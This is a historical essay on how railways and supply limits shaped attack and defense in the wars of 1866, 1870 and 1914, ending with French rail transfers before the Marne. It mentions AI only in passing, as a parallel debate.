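# Railways and the defender's advantage in 1914, and what it suggests for AI

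## How armies used railways, and what the wars of 1866 and 1870 seemed to teach

Railways first carried soldiers in 1830, and by 1914 every large army in continental Europe planned to go to war by train. General staffs, the officers who planned each country's campaigns, valued railways chiefly because the side that gathered its army sooner could cross the frontier while the enemy was still gathering his. In the First World War, however, railways often helped the defender more. He could bring up his reserves (troops not currently committed to battle) by train on his own network, while the attacker had to walk forward from the last working station and haul his food and shells. Political scientists use the term offense-defense balance for how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, when both sides have similar resources, and railways are one of the cases they argue over. A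 similar argument has begun about artificial intelligence, which can help both attackers and defenders prepare faster.

### Moving a corps by train

A division in 1914 was a self-contained fighting formation of roughly 15,000 to 18,000 men, and a corps usually had two or three divisions. On mobilization, reservists travelled to their depots and units filled up to war strength. The mobilized units then moved to their starting positions for the campaign. This movement, called concentration, was the part that staffs spent years timing.

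Lepage (2012), in *Du plan stratégique au plan de transport*, describes how the French organised troop transport by rail. Every troop train ran at 30 km/h and had 50 goods wagons with a total length of 350 metres, so that any set of wagons could replace any other. A line carried 48 trains a day, one every half hour, and planners could raise that to 56. A corps with its staff, guns, cavalry and services filled 60 trains if it had two divisions and could need more than 100 if it had three. The timetable also included loading and unloading times, which depended on the tracks, platforms and lifting gear at each station.

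Take a 60-train corps with one line to itself and 300 km to go. At one train every half hour, about 30 hours pass between the first departure and the last. Each train needs 10 hours for the journey. The last men therefore arrive some 40 hours after the first train left, plus the time for loading and unloading. On foot, at 25 km a day, the corps would need 12 days. With N trains, f departures an hour, a distance d and a speed v, the movement takes roughly

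T = N/f + d/v

and in this example three quarters of the total comes from N/f, the time it takes to send everybody off. Doubling the speed of the trains would save 5 hours; a second line would save 15. Distance hardly matters. A corps going 600 km instead of 300 arrives 10 hours later by rail, and 12 days later on foot. For very short moves, on the other hand, the train is no help at all, since over 30 km or so the corps could walk about as fast as the railway could dispatch it. French planners knew this and, as Lepage notes, put the density of traffic ahead of the speed of the trains.

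Railways did not automatically move armies faster than marching. In 1850 Austria sent 75,000 men about 150 miles by rail to the Silesian frontier, and the move took 26 days, as long as it would have taken on foot (Pratt 1915, *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest*). The lines were single-track, there were too few staff and wagons, and nobody had drawn up transport regulations beforehand. The next year a division of 14,500 men, with nearly 2,000 horses and 48 guns, covered 187 miles by rail in two days, when the same journey by road would have taken an estimated fifteen. Troops who travelled by train also arrived in better condition. A British officer quoted by Pratt estimated that a force of 50,000 marching for ten days would lose 2,000 to 2,500 men to ordinary causes, even in fair weather with plenty of food and no enemy in sight.

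An army that left its trains still faced the older limits on supply. William T. Sherman, a Union general in the American Civil War, held that an army dependent on wagons could not operate more than a hundred miles from its base, because the teams ate the contents of the wagons on the way out and back. A railway moves the base forward to the railhead, the last station trains can reach. Beyond it, men and supplies must go on by foot, wagon or lorry, and Sherman's limit applies again. An invader can push his railhead forward only as fast as his engineers can seize the enemy's track, repair it and guard it.

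The defender's trains, meanwhile, still run behind his front. Moving a reserve corps 300 km by rail takes 40 hours, in which time an attacker on foot covers about 40 km. The best railway for such moves is a lateral line (in French, a *rocade*), which runs parallel to the front and lets troops pass from one sector to another. Soldiers say that a force has interior lines when it can move between threatened sectors faster than its enemy can. Time counts as well as distance, so although the phrase suggests an army with shorter distances to cover than the enemy around it, a long detour by train may be faster than a short march.

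### Prussia's head start in 1866

Prussia's war against Austria gave general staffs their model of an offensive by rail. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, made the case for such an offensive in *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria* on 2 April 1866, almost three months before the invasion. He could use five railway lines to the borders of Saxony and Bohemia (then an Austrian province, now the western half of the Czech Republic), and he expected to concentrate the army there in 25 days. Austria had one line into Bohemia and would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men.

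Von Moltke worried less about the 40,000 or so soldiers of Bavaria, a likely ally of Austria, than about its railway from Regensburg to Prague, which could shorten the Austrian concentration by about 15 days. He calculated that by the 31st day Austria could bring at most 100,000 men from the rest of the empire over its own single line, but 182,000 if it could also use the Bavarian one. The Bavarian line would therefore give Austria some 80,000 more men if the battle came early. So von Moltke wanted Berlin to decide for war before Vienna did, and promised that this would bring "the decisive advantage of the initiative".

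The Prussian concentration went well. Between 16 May and 5 June, trains delivered 197,000 men, 55,000 horses and 5,300 wagons, according to Kelley (2022), in *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college. Austria started three weeks earlier but lost its lead because it took six weeks and Prussia took three. Railways account for only part of that gap. The Austrian monarchy feared revolts, so it kept regiments away from their home provinces to ensure that soldiers had no ties to people they might have to suppress. On mobilization, men had to cross the empire to join their regiments.

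Prussia's five railway lines ended at points scattered along some 300 miles of frontier, so its armies entered Bohemia well apart from one another. Austria, in the middle of the arc, had interior lines, with shorter distances to cover, but its troops reached the border too slowly to beat the Prussian columns one by one. The Prussian armies came together on 3 July at the battle of Königgrätz. Prussia's victory there also owed something to its infantry's breech-loading rifle, which fired about four times as fast as the muzzle-loaders of most European armies, and to the partly lucky arrival of one of its three armies on the Austrian flank.

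Supply had collapsed by then. Contractors and railway companies pushed goods toward the frontier whether or not anyone there could unload them. The staff officer who understood the transport system had left Berlin with Moltke's headquarters, and nobody in the capital took over directing the trains. Each corps of about 30,000 men had a transport battalion of 292 men to load its wagons and drive them forward. Only two main roads ran along the line of advance, and fighting troops had first claim on both. Bread from Berlin's bakeries piled up at the border and rotted. By the end of the seven-week campaign, 18,000 tons of provisions had gone to waste in railway wagons, while the army lived poorly off Bohemian villages.

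Many Prussians fought at Königgrätz on empty stomachs. That evening, with daylight left, Moltke ordered a day of rest instead of a pursuit. Kelley suspects that hunger contributed to the decision, though the thousands of wounded on the field would explain it almost as well. France had had a similar experience in Italy in 1859. Its railways had carried troops toward the front about six times as fast as marching, but the day after a victory over the Austrians the men had only mouldy biscuit to eat and could not follow the retreat, as Pratt relates. In both wars the enemy made peace before the shortage could do the winner more serious harm.

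### Trains and fortresses in 1870

Moltke's staff spent the next four years rehearsing. A practice concentration took 32 days in November 1867, and by 1870 the time had fallen to 20 days. Kelley points out that none of these exercises included moving supplies.

When war with France came in July 1870, nine lines carried the German armies to the frontier. Pratt counts 1,200 trains between 24 July and 3 August, carrying 350,000 men, 87,000 horses and 8,400 guns and vehicles. France had, if anything, the better network. Four-fifths of it had double track, according to the popular history site HistoryNet, and French companies moved some 300,000 men toward the front in three weeks with only two accidents. But the army wasted much of this capacity. Units missed their trains, some trains left half empty, and commanders at the far end had no destination orders ready, so whole regiments sat waiting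 in their carriages. The French had also planned to open the war with an invasion, but they could not gather enough troops in time. Better staff preparation, rather than better track, seems to have let Germany attack instead.

Many of the opening battles were fought within 40 miles of the border, which suited an army that marched to battle from its railway stations. By early September the Germans had shut one of the two main French armies inside the fortress of Metz and captured the other, along with Emperor Napoleon III, at Sedan.

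Behind the German armies, the supply system had jammed again. On 5 September, 2,322 loaded wagons stood on five railway lines with 16,830 tons of provisions, enough to feed the German Second Army for 26 days. Even if men had unloaded the wagons, few road vehicles were available to take the food forward. The First Army had begun with 2,000 vehicles, but by 17 October only 20 were available. The invaders lived off the land, which worked because they were moving through rich farming country at harvest time. The countryside along the Second Army's route from Metz to the Loing, south of Paris, held about 100,000 tons of flour, and the army's men and horses consumed 6,500 tons on the way.

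Around Paris, however, some 200,000 German troops settled in for a siege in September, in a district whose crops and livestock the French had already removed. To bombard the city, they also needed a railway to bring up heavy guns and shells. But a fortress beside a railway could close the whole line with its artillery, even after the invading infantry had gone far past it, and the Germans had bypassed several French fortresses. Toul held out until 25 September and Strasbourg until 28 September. After that, German engineers still had to deal with the bridges and tunnels that the French had wrecked in the Marne valley.

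The attempt to bypass one of these obstacles went little better. Near Metz, construction crews took 48 days to lay 22 miles of track, and the autumn rains then undermined it. French railwaymen refused to work for the invader, so Germany brought in 3,500 of its own civilians to run the trains. Raids on the line became so troublesome that at one point Moltke assigned an entire corps to guard it. Trains finally reached the siege area on 22 November. Moltke had begun preparing the bombardment on 9 September, but it did not open until 5 January 1871, and in the meantime thousands of his soldiers had worked on the French harvest.

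The first through train ran nearly twelve weeks after Sedan. The delay did not save France, which had already lost its two main field armies. The campaign therefore did not test how such an invasion would fare, that far from its railheads, against a defender who still had his divisions and the trains to move them.

### Expectations of attack and defense

Most planners concluded from the two wars that speed favours the attacker. In both, the side that concentrated first and crossed the border had won, and staffs came to expect that the next war would also be short. By 1914 the French army held this view as firmly as the German army did. Lepage quotes Colonel de Grandmaison, an influential French staff theorist who believed that an offensive pushed to excess was the best form of safety, and describes strategists who wanted to use the railways at full capacity to leap at the enemy's throat.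 Scholars later called this outlook the "cult of the offensive".

Earlier writers had often expected railways to favor the defender. Friedrich Harkort, a Westphalian industrialist, argued in 1833 that a railway and a telegraph along the right bank of the Rhine, from Mainz to Wesel, would make a French crossing "scarcely possible", since German troops could reach the spot before the attempt got going. He was in effect describing a lateral line, and moving defenders quickly to a threatened point was also what mattered in 1914. In the same year as Harkort's proposal, a French deputy, de Bérigny, asked his parliament whether a country that could send large forces to any point on its frontiers in a few days would not become invincible. Moltke wrote in 1843 that a few million spent on railways would do more for national defense than the same money spent on new fortresses. Kelley finds that Prussian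 staff officers in the 1850s still thought of the train mainly as a defensive tool, for reinforcing threatened sectors and keeping the frontier fortresses in touch with one another.

The English engineer William Bridges Adams went further in 1859, during a scare about a French landing. He called the railway system especially suited to defense and of little use to invaders, though he was thinking more of guns than of troops. He reasoned that a heavy gun on a railway truck could travel along the coast to wherever the enemy tried to land, so one mobile gun might replace ten in fixed forts. This argument has little bearing on armies moving inland, but it rests on the same fact, that the defender already holds the track when the invader arrives.

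Many people on both sides of the Rhine disagreed. One German pamphleteer of the 1830s described the fear of a hundred thousand Frenchmen descending on peaceful valleys at the speed of birds. In the French parliament in 1842, a speaker named Marschall warned that Germany's new railways toward the Rhine would let it concentrate its troops in 24 hours and invade the next day with 400,000 men, and claimed that the Germans called them "aggressive lines". Twenty years later, the French state engineer Pierre Charié-Marsaines warned again of an offensive war by rail (Mitchell 1992, *The Great Train Race*).

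These writers disagreed less than it seems, because they were describing different stages of a war. Harkort and de Bérigny imagined a defender who knew where the enemy would attack and hurried troops there along his own railway lines. Marschall was thinking of the days before that, when neither army was in position and the outcome depended on which arrived first. A war that ends soon after the opening battles, as in 1866, gives the defender little chance to move troops in the way Harkort described. Even in 1870, the decisive losses came within about six weeks of mobilization. Officers who studied those campaigns understandably remembered the advantage of arriving first.

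### The building race and the plans of 1914

If the army that concentrated faster would win, each side had to match the other's railways. *War by timetable?* (Stevenson, 1999) calls the resulting competition the railway race. France began with the Freycinet Plan of the late 1870s, which subsidized new lines and designated a network of nearly 8,000 km that would discreetly double as military connections. French companies laid an average of 1,128 km of new track a year between 1880 and 1885, but only 322 km a year between 1893 and 1906. Germany, with its larger industry, pulled ahead. Its factories built 1,500 locomotives a year, while French factories built about 350 to 500. Mitchell reports that from the turn of the century France bought a third of its locomotives from Germany.

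Building more track did not always help a country defend itself. Merchants in France and in Alsace, which Germany had annexed in 1871, wanted a railway through the Vosges mountains between them. French military planners objected to all nine proposed routes because each might give a German army quick access to the fortress of Épinal. They preferred a tunnel that stayed on French soil and linked Épinal with Belfort, another fortress town. A country could also protect itself through its gauge, the distance between the rails. Russia's gauge differed from Germany's, so German trains could not run straight across the border. Pratt took a broader gauge as a sign that a country cared more about guarding its own territory than about invading its neighbors. Both cases fit Harkort's view that lines behind the frontier help the defender, while a line across it helps whichever side is advancing.

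By 1914 the French network could run about 480 military trains a day, 48 on each of ten lines, and the German network about 720. A corps needed 60 trains, so France could send off eight corps a day and Germany twelve, if enough stations could load them. The French staff expected Germany to concentrate its active corps in eleven days and aimed to match that. Faster trains would have gained little, so the engineers added capacity. They widened a stretch of the line from Paris toward the Lorraine frontier from two tracks to four, which let two corps travel side by side. At Revigny they built flyovers so that three corps could pass through without obstructing one another.

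Railways did less for movement along the front. French lines converged on Paris, and the few lateral lines lay far from the frontier. Before the war, staff officers had worked out routes for shifting troops sideways, with some difficulty, and much of that traffic would have to squeeze through the belt railways around the capital.

Plan XVII, the French war plan of 1913, relied mostly on the eastern rail network. General Joseph Joffre, chief of the general staff, had wanted to attack through Belgium, but the prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, ruled that out in February 1912 for diplomatic reasons and directed the offensive toward Lorraine. As a result, Lepage writes, the eastern railway was saturated while the northern railway still had plenty of spare capacity. France completed its concentration on schedule on the evening of 18 August 1914, after running more than 5,000 trains, and Germany's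 also went smoothly. Neither side therefore gained the kind of lead that Prussia had over Austria in 1866. When both armies are in place at about the same time, neither gains the initiative by concentrating quickly, and the advantage depends on what each side can do with its railways afterward.

Germany also needed speed because it expected to fight France and Russia at once. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff from 1891 to 1905, developed a plan to defeat France first, which his successors revised. Most of the army would go west by train and then wheel through Belgium and northern France on foot, while a small force held the east. After France was beaten, trains would carry the troops back across Germany to meet the Russians, whose reservists had to travel an average of 600 to 700 miles to the front. But the time this plan relied on was shrinking. Schlieffen had assumed that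 Russia could run 200 military trains a day toward the frontier. By 1914, after French loans and new construction, it could run 360, and the Russian army was only three days behind the German in reaching the front, according to HistoryNet. The western half of the plan also depended on captured railways. Planners assumed that the railheads would stay within 75 miles of the marching armies, a distance Sherman's wagons could have covered, but in 1914 supply still fell behind.

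## The German advance beyond its railheads, August and September 1914

Germany deployed seven armies in the west, and the three on the right wing had the longest march. Alexander von Kluck's First Army, with 320,000 men, took the outside of the wheel through Belgium. Karl von Bülow's Second Army, with 260,000, and Max von Hausen's Third, with 180,000, advanced beside it. Trains had brought them to the frontier on schedule, but from there they walked past Liège, the fortress city that guarded the Meuse crossings, and on toward France.

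*The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914*, a study based largely on German regulations and staff manuals, traces First Army's progress on the map. The army covered the 155 km from Liège through Brussels to Mons in seven days, arriving on 23 August. It fought its way another 165 km by 30 August, and its left wing advanced a further 110 km to the Marne by 5 September. The three stages averaged 22, 24 and 18 km a day. German field regulations set 22 km as a normal day's march, so the army kept up the standard pace for two weeks while fighting several battles. The railhead would have had to advance at the same rate to stay close behind it.

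### Broken bridges and a fortress across the line

An invader can relay torn-up track fairly quickly, but bridges and tunnels take far longer to restore, and the railways of hilly eastern Belgium depend on both. The Belgians wrecked what they could as they fell back. Their most damaging demolition was probably that of the railway bridge over the Meuse at Namur. It cut the line from Thionville, in German-held Lorraine, through Luxembourg to Namur, which would otherwise have supplied the right wing from the south-east.

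West of Namur, the direct railway to Paris ran through Maubeuge, a French fortress town just across the border. The garrison cut the lines around the town, and engineer detachments blew up railway bridges at Jeumont, Berlaimont and Fourmies.

Maubeuge was in poor condition for a siege. Most of its forts were masonry, built before 1885, and under French instructions of 1910 it was only to cover the concentration of the field armies and perhaps withstand a short siege. General Joseph Fournier, an engineer who became governor in March 1914, had his men strengthen the defenses around the clock, which exhausted them before the fighting began. Bülow's army went around the town to the east. German troops surrounded it in the last week of August and on 29 August opened fire with heavy howitzers, including some that had just demolished the forts of Namur. The forts could not withstand the shelling,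 but Fournier and his 49,000 men held out until 7 September, and the surrender took effect at noon the next day.

The German right wing began its retreat from the Marne on 9 September, so even if the bridges around Maubeuge had been intact, trains could have used the direct line for only about a day before the advance ended. Toul had blocked the railway in much the same way in 1870, but in 1914 France still had its field armies. The siege of Maubeuge also kept more than a division of infantry and a good deal of artillery away from Bülow.

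While Maubeuge held, the northern German armies had one through line, a roundabout single track from Trier through Liège, Brussels and Valenciennes to Cambrai. The detour existed partly because the Belgian network was dense. Roads to the Great War (2026), a history blog, draws a similar contrast for 1918, when the German railways between Flanders and Paris had few points whose loss could cripple them, while the British opposite them depended heavily on two yards, at Amiens and Hazebrouck.

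The detour could take at most 40 trains a day, which might have been enough for everyday supplies. In 1916 a British division needed 20 railway wagons a day, and one train of 40 wagons served two divisions, according to 1914-1918-online's *Transportation and Logistics*. The three German armies of the right wing had the strength of about 17 corps, or 34 divisions. At the British rate they would have needed 17 trains a day, plus more for ammunition. The same track also had to carry replacements, repair materials and the wounded, and British needs in 1916 are only a loose guide to German needs in 1914. Still, the number of trains was probably a smaller problem than where they had to stop.

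### Three distances for the same advance

Histories of the campaign disagree about how far the German armies had advanced beyond their railheads. David Stahel, a historian of the German army, wrote in 2009 that the right-wing armies east of Paris were operating 100 km from the nearest railhead. Holger Herwig's history of the Marne puts First Army 140 km beyond its railhead in early September. Brewminate's *Supply and Logistics in World War I* puts the "vanguard divisions" up to 100 miles (160 km) ahead.

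These three figures could all describe the same army within a single week, because each day's march added about 20 km to the gap. If trains ran no farther than Cambrai in the first days of September, the straight-line distance from the railhead was about 100 km at Villers-Cotterêts, where First Army fought a British rearguard on 1 September; about 130 km at the stretch of the Marne that Kluck's troops crossed on 3 September; and about 160 km at Esternay, near where his southernmost corps stood on 5 September.

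This is an inference from the map, and some stations farther forward may have opened during those days. Stahel's round figure also covers more than one army. But the map suggests that First Army passed the staff's limit of 75 miles (120 km) on about 2 September.

### How many wagons it would have taken

Beyond the railhead, the number of wagons an army needs depends on how much it uses, how long each trip takes and how much a wagon holds:

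wagons needed = daily tonnage × days per round trip ÷ load per wagon

If a force uses 100 tonnes a day and its wagons each carry one tonne and cover 25 km a day, a round trip to a railhead 100 km back takes 8 days. The force therefore needs 800 wagons on the road to deliver 100 tonnes each day. At 140 km, the round trip takes just over 11 days and the force needs 1,120 wagons.

The horses make this worse by eating part of the cargo, as in Sherman's case. If two horses pull each wagon and each eats 10 kg a day, they eat 160 kg of fodder on the 8-day trip. If that fodder comes out of the wagon's 1,000 kg load, 840 kg reaches the troops.

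| Distance to railhead | Round trip | Wagons for 100 tonnes a day | Fodder the team eats per trip | Wagons if that fodder comes out of the load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 8 days | 800 | 160 kg | about 950 |
| 140 km | 11.2 days | 1,120 | 224 kg | about 1,440 |
| 160 km | 12.8 days | 1,280 | 256 kg | about 1,720 |

A railhead 60% farther back therefore requires about 80% more wagons.

A real corps used much more than 100 tonnes a day. *The tempo of operations* reconstructs a typical German corps of 1914 as 44,600 men, 16,250 horses and 2,550 vehicles. At 10 kg each, the horses alone would eat about 160 tonnes a day. Even by the simpler formula, hauling that fodder from a railhead 140 km back would take about 1,800 wagons. That is about 70% of the corps's vehicles, a total that includes its field kitchens, bakeries and hospital wagons. No army could campaign that way, so the horses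 had to eat whatever grew along the route.

The formula also assumes that the front stands still. A loaded wagon that covers 25 km a day, following an army that marches 22 km a day, gains only 3 km a day. If it starts 100 km behind, it needs about 33 days to catch up. Horse-drawn columns could catch up sooner by forced marches, or when the army stopped to fight. But as long as First Army kept up its regulation pace, a wagon loaded at a distant railhead was of little use to it.

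The wagons also could not always move at 25 km a day, because the roads were full. At 10 metres of road for each vehicle and its team, the vehicles of a single corps would stretch for 25 km, more than a day's march, before counting any infantry. Armies had acquired much of this transport since their last war. An infantry battalion had 20 horses and 4 wagons or carts in 1866 or 1870, but by 1914 it had 48 horses and 15 vehicles, plus its share of the regiment's machine-gun company. In *The wheel that broke*, a chapter of his book *Supplying War*, first published in 1977, the military historian Martin van Creveld (2023) identifies this congestion and the strain of marching for 25 days without a break as main difficulties of the early weeks.

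### Shells, fodder, lorries and men

Food was the easiest problem to solve, since the Germans could take most of it from the country they crossed, as they had in 1870. Ammunition was harder to supply than it had been in 1870. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* reports from the book that the Prussian army fired only 56 rifle rounds per infantryman and 199 rounds per gun in the whole war of 1870–71, less than it had carried at the start. By 1914 guns fired far more and could destroy one another, so an army in battle needed a steady flow of shells, spare parts and new equipment from home. Armies had also grown. France had fewer than 500,000 trained men in 1870 and more than four million in 1914, though its population had grown by less than 10%.

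The German army therefore gave ammunition priority over everything else, including petrol. *No Arrangements to Feed any Horses*, an article on a site about the German army of 1914, reports that drivers often could not find fuel for the lorries that were supposed to carry the ammunition.

Fodder was a low priority. The army had about one horse for every three men, compared with one for every four in 1870, but the staff made no special arrangements to feed them and left the problem to lower-level commanders. The cavalry suffered most. Each cavalry division was supposed to draw its supplies from a designated corps, but the divisions often moved between armies and had to beg from the nearest corps. Many horses ate green grain from the fields and fell ill. Some artillery horses reportedly died before they crossed into Belgium.

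Records of horse losses are poor. The archivists who later compiled Germany's official history could not find figures for a single cavalry division. Herwig, in an article for HistoryNet, cites the one infantry division that kept count, the 22nd, which lost about 30% of its horses, mostly to exhaustion, colic, saddle sores and bad shoeing. One division may not be typical. But horses also pulled the guns and shells, so losses near that scale would have reduced the army's firepower as well as its transport.

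Lorries were the obvious answer to the wagon problem. A lorry that carried three tonnes and covered 100 km a day would make the round trip to a railhead 140 km back in about three days, and deliver as much as a dozen horse-drawn wagons. But by early September about 60% of First Army's motor transport had broken down, and the lengthening route reduced deliveries further. A fleet with 40% of its lorries still running, on trips of 140 km instead of 100 km, can deliver only about 29% of what the full fleet could at the shorter distance.

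The men were in little better shape. First Army had marched about 500 km since leaving Germany and had lost 20,000 men killed, wounded or sick. Everything History 101 (2015) quotes a member of Kluck's staff who recorded on 2 September that the soldiers had marched 40 km a day for four days and were staggering along in rags with their eyes shut. There is more reason to doubt the distance than the men's condition, because four such days would add up to 160 km, more than First Army's left wing advanced between 30 August and 5 September. The officer may have been describing the hardest-driven units or counting every detour.

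Kluck and Bülow together had 580,000 men at the start of August and 372,000 at the Marne. Exhaustion and battle account for only part of the difference. During August Helmuth von Moltke the younger, chief of the general staff, also sent two corps to fight the Russians and assigned other troops to besiege Antwerp and Maubeuge.

### Did supply stop the Germans?

Historians agree that the right wing was in trouble by early September, but disagree about whether this cost Germany the battle of the Marne or would only have prevented the army from going much farther if it had won.

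Petersen (2008), in *The Schlieffen War Plan*, a paper for the US Marine Corps staff college, puts most of the blame on supply. He argues that Schlieffen and the younger Moltke knew about the difficulties and chose to ignore them. Schlieffen planned the rail movement in detail but gave little thought to what would happen beyond the railheads, where the armies were to live off conquered territory. This fits the evidence well. Petersen's claim that poor logistics prevented the army from using speed and maneuver is harder to accept, because First Army marched at the regulation rate until the end of August. *The tempo of operations* puts the Germans about five days ahead of Schlieffen's schedule, though well to the east of where he had wanted them.

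Stahel makes the argument more precisely, using the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of a culminating point, the moment when an attacker has advanced so far that he no longer has the strength to continue. He argues that the German offensive passed this point before the battle of the Marne. Underfed horses needed a week for each round trip to the railhead, and the right wing became disastrously short of ammunition. He adds that German officers never faced up to this failure during or after the war, and repeated it in the Soviet Union in 1941.

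The German postwar literature gives him some support. Petersen notes that several retired officers insisted that Schlieffen's plan would practically have guaranteed victory if Moltke had carried it out properly. They included Wilhelm Groener, who had run the army's railways in 1914, and Hermann von Kuhl, Kluck's chief of staff. Both had good reason to prefer an explanation that blamed somebody else. Kuhl at least did not neglect logistics. He and another general wrote a treatise on how First Army moved and fed itself, which the US Army's staff school published in English as Kuhl and Bergmann (1929), *Movements and supply of the German First Army during August and September*.

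Van Creveld, by contrast, accepts that the plan was beyond the army's means but does not think supply decided the Battle of the Marne. Even if the Germans had won, he argues, their advance would soon have petered out because the railheads could not keep up, the horses lacked fodder and the men were exhausted. In his account, supply limited how far the army could go, but the Germans lost the battle before they reached that limit.

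Herwig also looks for causes of the defeat other than supply, even though his own book documents the state of First Army's transport. In his HistoryNet article he stresses choice, chance and command. He asks many what-if questions, such as what would have happened if Moltke had kept the two corps he sent east, or if the army commanders had refused to retreat, but none about better supply. Yet he also quotes Gerhard Tappen, Moltke's chief of operations, who had spent August predicting victory. After the war, Tappen thought that even if Kluck had beaten the French outside Paris, the victory would not have been decisive. If First Army had then turned on the British, he expected that both sides would have ended up utterly exhausted and in a stalemate. His view is close to van Creveld's conclusion.

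The battle seems to favor van Creveld. The German armies between Paris and Verdun entered it with 3,300 guns against 3,000, and they were still attacking in places after several days of heavy fighting. They retreated because the French and British threatened to surround First and Second Armies, which had drifted apart. Supply caused the defeat only if shortages opened that gap or kept the Germans from closing it, and Stahel's point about ammunition does not quite show that. Supply did contribute indirectly. Bülow lacked the troops besieging Maubeuge, and tired men and horses could not move quickly to where he and Kluck needed them.

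The retreat eased the supply problem. The Germans fell back about 65 km and dug in on the heights north of the Aisne. An army that had been 140 km from its railhead would now have been roughly 75 km away, and a wagon could make the round trip in six days instead of eleven.

Tiredness alone cannot explain the result either, because the French and British had marched just as far in the same heat. Kluck said in 1918 that the main reason for the German failure was that French soldiers could attack after ten days of retreat, half dead with fatigue, which German war academies had never considered. But the French were better placed, because each day's march brought them closer to their trains and took the Germans farther from theirs.

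## French transfers by rail and the Battle of the Marne

The long retreat gave Joffre time to rearrange his armies. His offensives in Lorraine and the Ardennes had failed, with some 260,000 casualties. On 24 August he gave up Plan XVII and began to move troops west from Lorraine by rail, according to The Past's *Miracle on the Marne*. When Joffre took over the army in 1911, a parliamentary deputy named Driant had complained that he looked like a stationmaster, a description Lepage thinks was more apt than Driant intended.

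### The orders of 25 August

Joffre set out the new plan in General Instruction No. 2 at 10 p.m. on 25 August. The northern armies would keep retreating while the First and Second Armies, in the east, held the Germans in front of them. A new force, strong enough to attack, would gather on the left wing. VII Corps, four reserve divisions and perhaps another active corps were to arrive by train in front of Amiens, about 115 km north of Paris, between 27 August and 2 September, then strike toward Arras and Bapaume.

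The government was more worried about the capital. At 5 a.m. the same day the minister of war, Adolphe Messimy, had ordered Joffre to send at least three active corps to Paris if the armies had to retreat. Joffre did not change his plan, but most of the troops he sent to Amiens ended up outside Paris anyway.

The transfers depended on the eastern front holding with fewer men. On 24 August nine German corps faced nine French corps there, and the Germans were advancing toward the Gap of Charmes, an opening between the fortresses of Toul and Épinal. The two French armies, one on each side of the gap, attacked the German flanks on 25 August and forced a general withdrawal. The worst danger in Lorraine had therefore just passed when Joffre issued his instruction that night. The garrisons of Belfort, Épinal and Verdun gave up every man they could spare.

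### Two journeys to the left wing

General Michel-Joseph Maunoury, who had been leading reserve divisions east of Verdun, received orders that night to take his staff to Montdidier, south-east of Amiens, and form the Sixth Army. Joffre's official account of the campaign, *French Review of the War*, lists the army's troops as two corps, five reserve divisions and a Moroccan brigade.

This army's first deployment failed. Joffre admits that Kluck's men marched so fast that they reached the area while the French were still getting off their trains. Maunoury had to send his divisions into battle one at a time, straight from the station. On 29 August some of them held up a larger German force for a day and a night near Proyart, on the Somme, and then the whole army fell back toward Paris. Railways could bring troops to a threatened sector in a few days, but only if the stations there stayed in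 French hands until the last train had unloaded.

The retreat left Maunoury's troops in a useful position. Kluck turned south-east to pursue the British and the French Fifth Army, and Maunoury's troops were able to withdraw without serious interference, according to *Military Operations*, the British official history. By 3 September they were resting and reorganizing north-east of Paris, on the flank of Kluck's army, which had driven them there.

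A second wave of trains then brought IV Corps from the Third Army, near Verdun. *Analysis Battle of Albert (1914)* (2011), an anonymous and partly garbled web text, says the move took 109 trains between 2 and 6 September, a believable number for a large corps. At the standard rate of 48 trains a day, they would take about 55 hours to send off, and a journey of 350 km would add 12 hours. The total would be just under three days, but IV Corps took about four. Civilians fleeing Paris had overwhelmed the lines running south from the city, and some reinforcements had to leave their trains farther from the front than planned.

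Even so, the train saved a great deal of time. Verdun is about 225 km from Paris in a straight line, so at 22 km a day IV Corps would have arrived on foot around 12 September. VII Corps, which came from Alsace, would also have arrived around 12 September if it had set out from Belfort on 26 August and walked the 360 km to Paris. That was three days after the German right wing began to retreat. The two reserve divisions from the area between Verdun and Toul had a shorter march and might just have arrived in time, between 5 and 7 September, but with no time to rest.

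Joffre formed the Ninth Army to fill a gap of about 40 km between the Fourth and Fifth Armies. Its commander, General Ferdinand Foch, came from Lorraine, where he had led a corps, but most of his troops were already retreating on that part of the front and did not need to travel by train. He received IX and XI Corps and two reserve divisions from the Fourth Army, the 42nd Division from the Third Army, and the 1st Moroccan Division.

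Joffre writes that by 4 September he had drawn two more corps, two infantry divisions and two cavalry divisions from his right, in the east, and divided them between his left and centre. He does not name them, but one of the corps may be IV Corps. The cavalry was probably the new corps under General Conneau, who had led three cavalry divisions in Lorraine in late August. *Military Operations* places Conneau's corps between the British and the Fifth Army at the beginning of September, with orders to close the gap.

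### How many divisions came by train

Between 23 August and 6 September, the number of French divisions facing the German right wing rose from 17.5 to 41. Many of these troops came on foot or were already near Paris, though popular accounts tend to credit the railway with the whole increase.

Paris had its own garrison under its military governor, General Joseph Gallieni. On 2 September he commanded four territorial divisions, made up of older reservists, and a territorial brigade (Herwig 2020, *The Marne, 1914*, first published in 2009). A fifth territorial division soon joined them, along with the 61st and 62nd Reserve Divisions. Joffre had earlier sent these two reserve divisions from the Paris garrison to Arras. They lost heavily in the north and came back with Maunoury.

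| Troops | Divisions | Where they came from | How they got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| VII Corps (one active division and the 63rd Reserve Division) | 2 | Alsace | Train to the Amiens area, then on foot to Paris |
| 55th and 56th Reserve Divisions | 2 | Between Verdun and Toul | Train to the Amiens area, then on foot to Paris |
| IV Corps | 2 | Third Army, near Verdun | Train to the Paris area |
| 61st and 62nd Reserve Divisions | 2 | Paris garrison | North to Arras and Amiens, then back |
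| 45th Division | 1 | Algeria | By sea, then by train |
| Ninth Army | about 8 | Third and Fourth Armies | Mostly on foot |
| Territorial troops at Paris | 5.5 | Paris and elsewhere | Mostly in place already |

These add up to 22.5 divisions, one short of the increase of 23.5. The match may be partly luck, since it assumes that the total of 41 includes the territorials. By this count, trains brought six divisions from the eastern front, about a quarter of the increase. Six is a minimum, because some of the Ninth Army's units may have travelled partly by rail. A much higher figure, of 20 infantry and three cavalry divisions moved west from the German border by 10 September, covers the French centre as well as the left and includes troops who arrived during the battle.

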